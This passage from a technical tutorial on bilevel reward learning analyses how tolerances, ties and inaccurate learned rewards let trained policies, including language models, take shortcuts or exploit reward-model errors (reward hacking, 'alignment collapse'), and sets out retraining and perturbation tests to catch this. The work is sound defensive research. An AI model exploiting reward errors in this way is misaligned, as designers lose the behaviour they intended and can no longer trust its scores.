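[ 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 log(p/(1 − p)) ] / (x − 0.3).

Near p = 1 the first term dominates. After T steps, the probability of the shortcut is therefore about 1/(T(x − 0.3)), and the value gap is about 1/T for any bonus clearly above 0.3. These are the results after 1,000 steps:

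| Bonus x | Value gap | Probability of the shortcut | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.0013 | 13% | 0.290 |
| 0.35 | 0.0012 | 2.3% | 0.198 |
| 0.6 | 0.0010 | 0.3% | 0.303 |

The three runs would look about equally close to optimal on a monitor that tracks only the value gap. Their policies differ a lot, though, because taking the shortcut barely lowers the policy's value near a tie. The best bonus for a run of this length is 0.350, almost the same as the 0.345 that the worst-case formula gives for ε = 0.001.

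### Relaxing complementarity

Solvers that use the KKT encoding often introduce a tolerance of their own. They replace each condition m(s, a) w(s, a) = 0 with m(s, a) w(s, a) ≤ t for a small positive t and then reduce t toward zero. In the two-action example, the relaxed conditions are

p(V − x) ≤ t and (1 − p)(V − 0.3) ≤ t.

With p = 1 and V = 0.3, the second condition holds automatically and the first becomes 0.3 − x ≤ t, so the smallest permitted bonus is 0.3 − t. Relaxing complementarity has the same effect as a tolerance that favors the designer, because the solver can pick the policy that is best for the designer.

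At t = 10⁻⁸ the solver returns a bonus of 0.29999999, which most software would display as 0.3. The solver has converged correctly, and its answer is extremely close to the optimistic solution. But this bonus is just below the tie at 0.3, so an exact optimizer takes the shortcut.

In larger problems the errors add up. The value gap is at most the sum of m(s, a) w(s, a) over all states and actions, so with 40 state-action pairs the gap can be as large as 40t. Requiring the fixed margin described earlier moves the bonus in the safe direction instead.

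### Tiny violations with large effects

In the two-action example, the tolerance completely changes the trained policy but barely changes the bonus. In other two-level problems, it can also move the designer's choice a long way. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that looks well behaved. For every choice by the leader, the lower level has exactly one solution, its feasible set is convex, and both Slater's condition and strict complementarity hold. The leader's problem is linear and also has exactly one solution.

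The lower level contains a chain of variables with

y₁ + yₙ = ½ and yᵢ² ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for i = 1, …, n − 1.

Since each variable must be at least the square of the one before, yₙ cannot be zero, but it can be as small as about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ when n = 6. The follower's preference over two further variables, which matter greatly to the leader, is multiplied by yₙ. As long as yₙ is positive, this preference determines both variables. If a solver rounds yₙ down to zero, the follower becomes indifferent among all possible values of the two variables.

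Suppose the leader chooses x₁ and x₂, each between 1 and 100, to maximize its payoff. The three possible answers are:

| How the solver treats the chain | x₁ | x₂ | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| With a small violation, ties in the leader's favor | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| With a small violation, ties against the leader | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Widening the permitted ranges can make the errors arbitrarily large. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the errors already occur at n = 6, where the lower-level problem has only 8 variables and 16 constraints. A stricter tolerance removes them for n = 6, but at n = 7 the smallest value of yₙ drops to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, far below what solvers normally resolve.

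The violated constraints are the nonlinear ones, yᵢ² ≤ yᵢ₊₁, so this result does not transfer directly to tabular policies, whose constraints are linear. Beck and colleagues also prove that in linear two-level problems, under mild conditions on the solver's output, every nearly feasible pair lies within a constant times ε of an exactly feasible one. They leave open whether convex nonlinear lower levels are equally safe.

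Reward learning falls between these two cases. In the linear problem, the leader's choice only shifts the right-hand sides of the lower-level constraints, whereas in reward learning the reward parameters multiply the policy. At x = 0.4 and p = 0.9, the value gap ε is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The designer has to change either the bonus or the probability by 0.1, which is √ε, to reach a pair with an optimal policy.

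In a finite MDP, the error cannot grow faster than this if the reward is linear in x and linear inequalities define the permitted x. When V is the optimal value function, the products m(s, a) w(s, a) add up to the value gap. If that gap is at most ε, one member of every pair is at most √ε. Setting that member to zero leaves a system of linear conditions that the current point violates by at most √ε. By a standard result called Hoffman's lemma, the distance to a solution of such a system is at most a constant times the violation. (For small enough ε, the system always has a solution.)

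However, the constant can be enormous, and rarely visited states are a likely reason. Suppose a policy reaches some state only after 33 consecutive events, each with probability one half, so about once in 10¹⁰ episodes. If the right action there earns 1 more than the wrong one, choosing the wrong action lowers the return by only 10⁻¹⁰, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ accepts any behavior in that state. This is harmless if f weights the state by how often the policy visits it. But if f includes a safety test that starts episodes in that state, the designer may predict that the policy passes when it fails.

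### A constraint that is slightly off

Royset gives an even simpler example of instability, in which the lower level chooses y to be either 0 or 1. It can be read as a usage limit on an action that earns x, which the designer sets between 1 and 2. The policy either takes the action (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), subject to the limit y ≤ 1, and the designer's loss is (y − ½)x. The limit has no effect because y never exceeds 1, so the policy always takes the action. The designer's loss is then x/2, which is smallest at x = 1, where it equals ½.

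Suppose someone estimates the limit as 0.999 instead of 1. The action becomes unavailable, so y has to be 0 and the designer minimizes −x/2. The answer jumps to x = 2, with a predicted loss of −1. The same jump occurs for any estimate below 1, however close. If the true limit is 1, the policy still takes the action, and the actual loss at x = 2 is 1.

The jump depends on the policy being deterministic. If y can be any probability between 0 and 1, the optimal policy under the estimated limit is y = 0.999, the designer still chooses x = 1, and the predicted loss is 0.499. Earlier, allowing randomized policies made the worst case worse, but here it makes the problem stable.

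Royset's general remedy is a "lifted" problem, which allows small violations but charges for them. Let the lower level minimize g(x, y) subject to h(x, y) ≤ 0, where g could be minus the return. The lifted problem is to minimize

f(x, y) + σ‖u‖ + θa

subject to h(x, y) + u ≤ 0 and, for every possible response z,

g(x, y) ≤ g(x, z) + κ · (violation of h at z) + a.

It has three new variables:

- u shifts the lower-level constraint, at a price of σ per unit.
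- a ≥ 0 is the amount by which the response may fall short of the best one, at a price of θ per unit.
- κ, between 0 and some cap, penalizes alternatives z that violate the constraint, so the list of alternatives does not have to change with x.

If the estimated limit is 1 − 1/ν, Royset sets σ to √ν and both θ and the cap on κ to the cube root of ν. Keeping y = 1 requires a shift of 1/ν, which adds only 1/√ν to the loss. From ν = 7 onward, the solution is x = 1 and y = 1, as in the true problem, with a loss of ½ + 1/√ν, or 0.51 when ν is 10,000. In Royset's other example, where a vanishing regularizer changed the answer, the shortfall term a provides the correction.

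The penalty weights have to grow without bound as the data improve, but slowly enough that each weight times the data error still goes to zero. So the designer needs to know roughly how fast the errors shrink.

For the solutions to converge to a true optimum, Royset also needs a calmness condition on the lower level. Let v(x, u) be the lowest value of g when the constraint is h(x, y) + u ≤ 0. The lower level is calm at x if some κ satisfies

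v(x, u) ≥ v(x, 0) − κ‖u‖ for every u.

Loosening the constraint slightly can then improve the response only proportionally. Partial calmness, by contrast, limits how much the designer gains from tolerating a value gap.

Royset proves that if the lower level is calm at some optimal x, then any limit of near-optimal lifted solutions, including their κ values, is optimal for the original problem. Royset also proves that this holds even when the κ values don't converge, provided that one κ also works for all x near the limit, a property called local calmness.

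Both conditions hold in a finite MDP with bounded rewards and fixed linear constraints, again by Hoffman's lemma, but they can fail when the constraints are learned. In the earlier example with a learned safety cost x and the rule xq ≤ 0, loosening the rule by u lets the policy earn up to 0.3u/x more. The required κ is 0.3/x, so the lower level is calm at each x but not locally calm at zero. With a squared constraint such as y² ≤ 0, calmness can fail even at a single point, because loosening the constraint by 0.0001 lets y move by 0.01.

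The lifted problem is optimistic, so it stabilizes the designer's prediction but not necessarily the trained policy. In the two-action example, it returns x = 0.3 and p = 1 for any θ above 0.5. If the designer underestimates the shortcut's reward by 0.001, it returns x = 0.299. The answer barely changes, but an exact optimizer still takes the shortcut.

### When protection is cheap

Game theorists have studied how much a leader loses by preparing for the worst nearly optimal response. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) let the follower choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below the best. The leader commits to a mixed strategy, which gives a probability for each of its actions, and assumes the follower will pick the permitted response that is worst for the leader.

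The cost depends on the inducibility gap Δ. This is the largest number such that, for every follower action, some leader strategy makes that action better than all the others by at least Δ. With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Gan and colleagues prove that for δ < Δ the leader's robust payoff is at least

(optimistic payoff) − δ/Δ.

The proof mixes the leader's optimistic strategy with a second strategy, under which the same follower action beats every other by Δ, and gives the second strategy weight δ/Δ. Payoffs are linear in the mixture, so that action now beats every other by at least δ, and no other action is within the tolerance. The leader gives up at most δ/Δ, because it departs from the optimistic strategy with only that probability.

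The two-action example is a game of this kind if the designer mixes between a bonus of 0 and a bonus of 1. Careful work leads by 0.7 when the bonus is 1, and the shortcut leads by 0.3 when the bonus is 0, so Δ = 0.3. For δ = 0.01, mixing the bonus of 0.3 with a little of the bonus of 1, as in the proof, gives a bonus of 0.31. This raises the loss by 0.005. The general bound, adjusted for a loss that ranges from 0 to 1.5, allows an increase of 0.05.

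This guarantee covers only followers that choose a single action. As the calculation at the start of this section showed, a randomized policy within the tolerance can put some probability on a much worse action. The same proof still bounds the loss in this case. Giving the intended action a lead of μ adds a loss of μ/Δ, and a policy with a value gap of at most ε then puts at most ε/μ of its probability on other actions. The total, μ/Δ + ε/μ, is smallest at μ = √(εΔ), where it equals 2√(ε/Δ). Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this bound by a factor of only 10.

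If Δ is zero, protection may be impossible. Gan and colleagues give an example in which the leader has one action and the follower has two that always tie. The optimistic payoff is 1, but the robust payoff is 0 for every positive δ. Reward learning has this problem when two actions have identical features but the designer values them differently.

In an MDP, each deterministic policy counts as a follower action, and Δ can be very small. Suppose two policies choose different actions only in a final state that one in a thousand episodes reaches. Rewards between 0 and 1 can separate them by at most 0.001, so the theorem gives no guarantee for tolerances of 0.001 or more. But the proof requires a large lead only for the policy the designer wants, so the designer can measure that lead instead of computing Δ for the whole problem.

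When the tolerance δ exceeds Δ, the leader's robust payoff can jump as δ changes, and more data may not help. Gan and colleagues construct games with payoffs estimated from T samples, in which every learning algorithm has at least a one-third chance of falling short by about 1/√T when δ < Δ. When δ ≥ Δ, that shortfall is at least one half, however large T is.

Computing the best robust strategy is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to within a small enough error. The mixed strategy in the proof is much easier to compute and is nearly as good when δ is far below Δ. Using the optimistic strategy unchanged is not a safe substitute, because in one example its payoff is at least one quarter below the robust optimum.

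### Tolerance at a positive temperature

With entropy or KL regularization, a Bellman penalty of at most ε keeps a tabular policy close to the optimal one, as noted earlier. Shen and colleagues use this to bound the effect on the designer. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance between policies, accepting such policies lowers the designer's best predicted loss by at most

L√(ε/τ).

The same bound applies to the loss after exact training, because replacing the predicted policy with the optimal one raises f by at most L√(ε/τ), and the predicted loss was no higher than the true optimum.

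With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 at τ = 1, 0.32 at τ = 0.1 and 1 at τ = 0.01. In the two-action example, a designer who expects the most favorable acceptable policy gets these results:

| Temperature τ | Bound | Bonus chosen | Predicted loss | Loss after exact training | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.504 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.256 | 0.381 | 0.347 |
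| 0.01 | 1 | 0.295 | 0.147 | 0.779 | 0.181 |

At temperature zero, the favorable assumption raises the designer's loss after training from about 0.15 to 1.145. At τ = 0.1 it raises the loss by only about 0.03, but at τ = 0.01 most of this protection is gone. To keep the bound at 0.1, the designer has to reduce the tolerance in proportion to the temperature, to 0.001 at τ = 0.1 and 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

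### Rewards for optimizers with known limits

Sometimes the designer knows how the optimizer falls short, rather than only a tolerance for its error, and can choose a reward that compensates. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that an agent with limited computation, memory or learning ability should often maximize a reward that differs from the designer's own.

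In Sorg and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from some positions it must plan eight steps ahead to see that it can reach a worm. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current location, and searched for the best weights at each planning depth.

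At depth zero the bird acts randomly under any reward, and from depth eight onward the designer's own reward is optimal. In between, the tuned reward helped substantially, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

In the second experiment, the worm was hidden until the bird reached it. With the designer's own reward, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.0060 it ate when moving randomly. With the tuned reward, it ate 0.0745, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that also remembered where it had already looked. The tuned reward gave eating a weight of only 0.147 and trying something new a weight of 0.989, so anyone who read it as a statement of the designer's goals would badly misunderstand those goals.

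Another experiment gave the bird an inaccurate model of a dark room. A reward that discouraged visits to places where the bird's predictions failed increased its intake from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step. Rewards tuned for this environment also worked well in a second one with a different modeling problem, and vice versa. This transfer is encouraging, but the environments were tiny and shared the same basic task. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis later adjusted the reward using experience from the agent's own lifetime.

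In the two-level problem, this approach replaces the response set S(x) with the policy that a particular training procedure returns. If the procedure is deterministic, ties no longer make the objective ambiguous. But the chosen reward then depends on details of the procedure, such as where the run starts and how long it lasts. Starting from p = 0.5 in the two-action example, the best bonuses are:

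| Gradient steps | Best bonus | Probability of the shortcut | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.470 | 7.7% | 0.311 |
| 1,000 | 0.350 | 2.3% | 0.198 |
| 10,000 | 0.315 | 0.7% | 0.165 |

Shorter runs need a larger bonus because the gradient is proportional to x − 0.3. If a team uses the bonus meant for a 10,000-step run but trains for only 100 steps, the policy still takes the shortcut 41 percent of the time.

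The starting point can matter even more, as in the earlier warm-start example. If the policy starts at p = 0.99, a designer who anticipates a run of 100 steps correctly chooses no bonus, which gives a loss of 0.014. If the team continues the run, the policy passes p = 0.5 after about 360 steps, and after 1,000 steps it takes the shortcut more than 99 percent of the time. A reward that depends on slow optimization can therefore fail when someone improves the optimizer or trains for longer.

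### Accurate rewards that train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that limited training also matters for language models. People usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the rewards are, but the speed of training does. In the two-action example, bonuses of 0.31 and 0.6 both rank careful work first, but a policy that starts at p = 0.5 needs about 10,800 steps to reach p = 0.99 with the smaller bonus and 360 with the larger one.

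Razin and colleagues measure the separation by the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the current policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower limit on training time by a factor of 10. The result applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

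For tabular policies, they also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others, so the policy quickly learns to produce it. The best reward model also depends on the starting policy, because a model may give clearly different rewards to the responses one policy tends to produce but nearly equal rewards to those of another.

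The main experiment used several reward models, scaled to a common range, to train Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A separate high-quality reward model stood in for the true reward. The experiment also included a compressed version of that model, which kept every ranking but moved the rewards closer together.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
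|---|---|---|
| Learned from the starting policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned from other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. During the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.940.

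These correlations come from only six reward models, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The negative correlation for accuracy is therefore weak evidence about typical reward models. The slow training under the compressed reward is stronger evidence, because compression changed the separation but not the rankings.

The advantage of the learned rewards was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under a learned reward than under the true one, and it could even fall as the policy exploited the learned reward's errors. The best reward can therefore depend on when training stops, so a designer who chooses one for a short run should not assume it will still be best for a longer one.

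## Testing a reward learning pipeline before trusting it

A reward chosen for one training run may fail in another, so a designer should test it on runs that weren't used to choose it. These tests can expose most of the failures described so far. But a reward can pass them all and still be bad, because a well-posed problem with poor data or a poorly chosen loss f has a stable but bad solution.

### Training new policies on the frozen reward

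The most useful test is to freeze the learned reward, train several new policies on it from scratch, and measure the designer's loss for each. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues call for this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) because most earlier work evaluated only the policy trained alongside the reward. A designer who needs only that policy can discard the reward, but the test matters when someone will reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different model. Razin and colleagues note that some teams choose a publicly available reward model instead of training their own, so none of the policies they train on it was trained alongside the reward.

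McKinney and colleagues ran the test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with synthetic preferences based on the true reward. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new ones worse.

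Their explanation is that a well-trained policy produces mostly good behavior, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad behavior to good. A new policy starts with random behavior, where the reward is unreliable. This is plausible, but they didn't see the same effect in a small tabular task.

In another tabular task, the agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The networks sometimes gave very high rewards to states in the other room, which the data rarely covered, and averaging reduced these errors. McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies directly, so unfinished training can't explain the failures. The cause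 was poor data, so a failed retraining test isn't enough to conclude that the two-level problem is ill-posed.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) got more encouraging results in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method starts from a human-written reward and learns a correction to it from preferences. New policies trained on the corrected reward were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. Training longer helped in the pandemic task, but much longer training made the glucose policy worse. The researchers recommend training new policies for as many steps as the method used while learning the reward. This is sensible, but it means the reward is only known to work for a certain amount of optimization.

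A few runs can easily miss a problem. If one new policy in five fails, five runs have a 33 percent chance of showing no failure, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent.

The runs should also vary the starting point or the optimizer, not just the random seed. In the two-action example at x = 0.3, exact gradient ascent from p = 0.5 always gives a loss of 0.65, so repeated runs agree despite the tie. Starting from p = 0.1 gives a loss of 1.05, and starting from p = 0.9 gives 0.25. Different optimizers can also reveal a tie, because they may break it differently.

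### Comparing the new policies with the predicted one

A method that anticipates the policy usually returns a predicted policy along with the reward. For the predicted policy and each new one, the designer should record both the return under the learned reward and the loss f. Together they help separate three causes of a disappointing result:

- If the new policies earn clearly more learned reward than the predicted one, the prediction was not optimal. In the two-action example with a penalty weight of 0.4, the method chooses no bonus and predicts careful work, which earns 0. New policies take the shortcut and earn 0.3.
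- If they earn the same learned reward but have a different loss, there is a tie or something close to one, as at x = 0.3.
- If they earn clearly less, the new runs are unfinished or stuck. In the earlier two-step example with x = 1, a policy that never starts careful work earns 0.3 instead of the predicted 1.

The accuracy of the return estimates limits this comparison. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.01, for example, the designer can't tell whether a policy whose estimated return is 0.005 lower than the predicted policy's is tied with it or slightly worse.

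### Varying the settings and the reward

The next test is to repeat the reward search with different penalty weights λ, temperatures τ and training lengths. Some change in the chosen reward is normal, since longer runs need a smaller bonus in the two-action example. A sudden change is more worrying, because a small change in the data might also cause one.

A local search can hide such a jump if each search starts from the previous answer. In the earlier example with τ = 0.1 and the loss wx + (1 − p), the best bonus drops to 0 once w passes about 1.71. But a sweep that gradually raises w keeps a positive bonus until w reaches 2.5, where that local minimum disappears. A sweep that lowers w from above 2.5 keeps the bonus at 0 until w falls to about 0.45. The designer should sweep in both directions or start each search from several rewards. If the results differ, there is more than one local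 solution, and the designer can compare their losses.

A designer can test for near-ties by perturbing the reward. Suppose the designer adds independent random noise between −0.01 and 0.01 to the reward of each action and trains to optimality. About 45 percent of the perturbed rewards produce the shortcut at a bonus of 0.301, 12.5 percent at 0.31, and none at 0.32. The margin check described earlier gives the same information when the optimal values are known, but perturbation also works when they aren't.

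Testing with random noise can miss reward changes that matter in longer tasks, because the noise partly cancels out. Over 100 steps without discounting, independent noise typically changes the return by about 10 times its size at a single step, while a consistent change in one direction changes the return by 100 times its size. A stricter test slightly lowers the reward for every action the predicted policy takes. The designer can also refit the reward on a random resample of the comparisons, which tests sensitivity to the data rather than to the reward itself.

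### Searching for the worst acceptable policy

New runs show only what a few optimizers return. To find the worst policy another optimizer might return, the designer can search for the policy with the highest loss f among those whose value gap is within the tolerance ε. In a finite MDP, this is a linear program if f is linear in the occupancy measure, since the tolerance adds one linear constraint. With a neural-network policy, the designer can train on f minus a multiple of the value gap and adjust the multiple until the gap is close to ε.

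The spread in learned return among the new runs gives a reasonable first value for ε. If ε is 0.001, a bonus of 0.31 in the two-action example allows the shortcut up to 10 percent of the time, for a loss of up to 0.255. A bonus of 0.35 allows the shortcut only up to 2 percent of the time, for a loss of up to 0.195. The larger bonus is therefore safer, even though its loss with an exact optimizer is 0.02 higher.

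With neural networks, a failed search does not prove that no bad policy exists. A successful search may find a policy that ordinary training would almost never produce, so that policy's loss is a reason for caution but does not predict the loss after ordinary training.

### What the experiments on anticipatory methods tested

Shen and colleagues tested their penalty method on three kinds of task:

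- In ten random Stackelberg games with 100 states, it gave the leader a higher return than a baseline in which each player followed its own gradient. The value penalty did best, and the follower's value gap fell to zero.
- On three Atari games, they compared it with the 2017 preference-learning method and with a policy trained on the true score. The two preference methods ended with similar scores on Seaquest, where the new one was more stable. On BeamRider and MsPacman the new method did better and came close to the policy trained on the true score.
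- In five random environments with ten states and two competing players, the designer could add up to 0.2 to each reward. The method beat a competing gradient-based method, and both beat leaving the rewards unchanged.

The penalty weights were small. The games used 2 for the value penalty and 7 for the Bellman penalty, and the incentive task used 4. In the games, the comparison policy for the value penalty took only one gradient step per update. On Atari, Shen and colleagues found training "very sensitive" to the coefficient on the designer's loss, and chose it so that this loss converged stably. Sweeping the coefficient would have shown whether the learned reward also changed abruptly.

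Chakraborty and colleagues tested PARL on one simulated walking task and two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and pressing a button. Simulated teachers, who sometimes made mistakes, provided the preferences. The baselines were PEBBLE (a preference-learning method that doesn't anticipate the policy), a version of PEBBLE that also uses unlabeled data, and a policy trained on the true reward. Averaged over five seeds, PARL came close to the true-reward policy and needed fewer samples than the other baselines. The researchers also inspected the behavior after 500,000 steps and found that PARL's policy opened the door while PEBBLE's got stuck.

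Neither paper reports training new policies on the final, frozen reward. The experiments are decent evidence that training the reward and policy together can produce good policies, but they don't show that the reward would produce a good policy in a new training run. In the Stackelberg games, the follower's zero value gap rules out a poor prediction, but other policies could still score equally well under the same reward.

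Zeng and colleagues came closer to a retraining test. In a 10 × 10 grid, the designer placed a goal, and the policy received more reward the closer it was to that goal. The designer wanted the goal near the center but also wanted the policy to favor moving down and right. Because the grid was small, they could compute the designer's objective exactly for every goal position the algorithm visited, which rules out poor predictions and unfinished training as sources of error in those values. But when policies tied, they used the one with the highest entropy, so the test doesn't show what would happen under a different tie-breaking rule.

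In their second experiment, they used pairwise preferences to train a small language model to write happy tweets. They report finding a substantially better solution than comparable methods did, and conclude from the experiments that a fixed temperature generally gives a suboptimal solution to the unregularized problem. A retraining test on a language model would need new training runs, because the exact optimal policy is not available.

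Other language-model studies test somewhat different things. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) alternates between improving the policy and fitting the reward to example responses, so the two also develop together. Gauthier and colleagues put the policy at the upper level. They point out that ordinary training ignores how the policy's responses affect the next reward model, and show that this can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and the resulting data reinforce those errors.

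Their remedy adds a term to the reward for each response, measuring whether training on that response would raise the policy's later rewards. If the model overrates a response and correcting the error would lower those rewards, the term is negative and discourages the response. The term can also favor responses that raise later rewards for bad reasons, so it doesn't always improve accuracy. Gauthier and colleagues report that the remedy prevented collapse in small simulations and with Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about one billion parameters.

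Collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. The paper's theory rules out ties between reward models, so collapse can happen even when the lower-level problem is well-posed.

### When an accurate reward still produces a bad policy

The ordinary two-stage pipeline fits the reward to a fixed dataset before training the policy, which avoids the two-level problem. But a reward that is accurate on average may still be very wrong about the behavior the trained policy chooses.

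Lukas (2025), summarizing *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, calls this an "error-regret mismatch". Regret measures how far a policy falls short under the true reward, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The error of a learned reward is its average distance from the true reward on the training distribution D, as a fraction of the true reward's range. A distribution is safe for an error limit e and a regret limit g if every learned reward with an error of at most e leads only to policies with regret below g.

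If D covers every state and action, it is safe for a small enough e. A sufficient condition is

e < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of returns / range of rewards) · D_min · g,

where D_min is the smallest probability that D gives to any state-action pair. This condition is demanding. The range of returns is at most the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, so the right-hand side is at most D_min · g/√2. With 10,000 equally covered pairs and a regret limit of 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.0007 percent of the reward range. The paper shows that the bound can't be improved by more than a factor of √2.

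A learned reward can have low average error under D and still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose a policy has regret of at least g, and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below e under D. If the learned reward matches the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, where it equals the true reward's maximum, its average error is still below e. But the bad policy now earns the maximum at every step, so it is optimal. Raising the reward on those pairs slightly more makes that policy the only optimal one, so the failure doesn't depend on how the optimizer breaks ties.

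For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for careful work and 0 for both the ordinary shortcut and a disguised one. The disguised shortcut makes up 0.1 percent of the data, and the learned reward wrongly gives it 1.1. The average error is 0.0011, but the policy that maximizes the learned reward always takes the disguised shortcut and has a regret of 1. The margin is 0.1 and every exact optimizer returns the same policy, so the tests for ties would all pass.

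In some tasks, no data distribution is safe. If 100 bad policies visit entirely different states and actions, any data distribution gives a total probability of 1 percent or less to the states and actions that at least one of them visits. Lukas suggests that chatbots face a similar problem, because they can give the same harmful answer in many unusual styles.

A KL penalty helps only partly. With full coverage and a small enough error, it guarantees a policy better than the reference policy, provided the reference isn't already optimal for the regularized true objective. But the penalized policy can still be bad if each prompt has a bad response that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose such a response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, and all other responses have equal learned rewards. At τ = 0.1, overrating the rare response by 1.38 is enough for the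 trained policy to produce it half the time. This adds only about 0.0000014 to the average absolute error in the reward.

These results describe the worst reward model that fits the data, and as Lukas acknowledges, they don't show how often real training produces such a model. The paper also gives exact linear conditions for a distribution to be safe without regularization, but these conditions depend on the true reward, so a designer usually can't check them.

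One practical response is to collect data from states that trained policies are likely to reach. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare trajectories from the current policy with those from a reference policy. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialized one barely changed their results, which they attribute to the importance of coverage. When half of the comparisons instead paired two trajectories from the current policy, learning was generally less stable and less efficient, although this mix eventually did better in the pandemic task.

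### Pessimistic reward models

Another safeguard is to make the learned reward pessimistic about behavior that the data don't cover. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this by adjusting an ordinary reward model before policy training. Their method, PET, minimizes

[ return of the anticipated policy − return of a reference policy ] + β · (preference loss),

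with both returns measured under the reward being adjusted. The anticipated policy samples several responses from a language model and picks the one with the highest reward. PET lowers the reward of such responses unless doing so would make the reward fit the human preferences much worse.

PET also anticipates the optimizer, but ties don't make its objective ambiguous. The objective depends on the policy only through its return under the learned reward, which is the same for all tied policies.

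Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy of the same type that the data cover well, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√N for N comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. The bound's constant is so large that, for rewards between −5 and 5 and 100,000 comparisons, the bound exceeds the whole reward range at ordinary confidence levels, so the theorem gives no useful numerical guarantee at that scale.

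The main experiment trained Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, to summarize online posts. A larger language model judged how often its summaries beat the human ones:

| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The improvement without a KL penalty is very large. It is also a good test of the reward, because the final policy came from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while PET's reward was learned in anticipation of a policy that picks the best of several samples. But the best pessimistic result is only 0.6 percentage points above the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, PET scored 98.3 percent and the best competing method scored 95.0 percent. These results suggest that pessimism can replace the KL penalty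 for small models, but they are weaker evidence that the resulting policies are much better.

Pessimism can also create ties. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally between careful work and the shortcut, and annotators prefer the shortcut 57 percent of the time. Let d ≥ 0 be the shortcut's lead in learned reward. An exact optimizer takes the shortcut, so its return exceeds the reference policy's by d/2, and the method minimizes

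d/2 + β · (average preference loss at d).

The ordinary fit gives d = 0.3. With β = 10, the best lead is only 0.10, and it is exactly zero for β below about 6.7. A weak preference then disappears, and the policy depends on how the optimizer breaks the tie. This might be fine if the preference was unreliable, but a designer should check for ties both before and after making a reward pessimistic.

### From symptom to cause

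The tests are most useful in combination, because several causes can produce the same high loss:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New policies earn more learned reward than the predicted one | The penalty is too weak, or the comparison policy barely trained | Raise λ and train the comparison policy from scratch |
| New policies earn equal learned reward but have different losses | A tie or near-tie | Require a margin |
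| New policies earn less learned reward than the predicted one | Training is unfinished or stuck | Train longer, change the starting policy, or separate the rewards more |
| The chosen reward jumps during a sweep | Two different rewards are almost equally good | Retrain on both and choose the more robust one |
| The learned reward approaches a constant as τ falls | The reward affects which pairs enter its own loss | Hold the pairs fixed during fitting |
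| The loss rises with longer training | The reward relied on limited optimization, or the policy found its errors | Limit training, or collect comparisons from later policies |
| All runs agree, but independent reviewers find bad behavior | The data or the designer's loss is wrong | Collect data on that behavior, revise f, or use a pessimistic reward |

The first five rows mostly concern the two-level problem and how a method solves it. The last row concerns what the designer measured, and the sixth can have either kind of cause.

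As an invented example, suppose a team designs a reward for a delivery robot. The designer's loss counts damaged parcels and late deliveries. The team tests its first reward, and then a second one that requires the intended policy to beat the alternatives by a margin:

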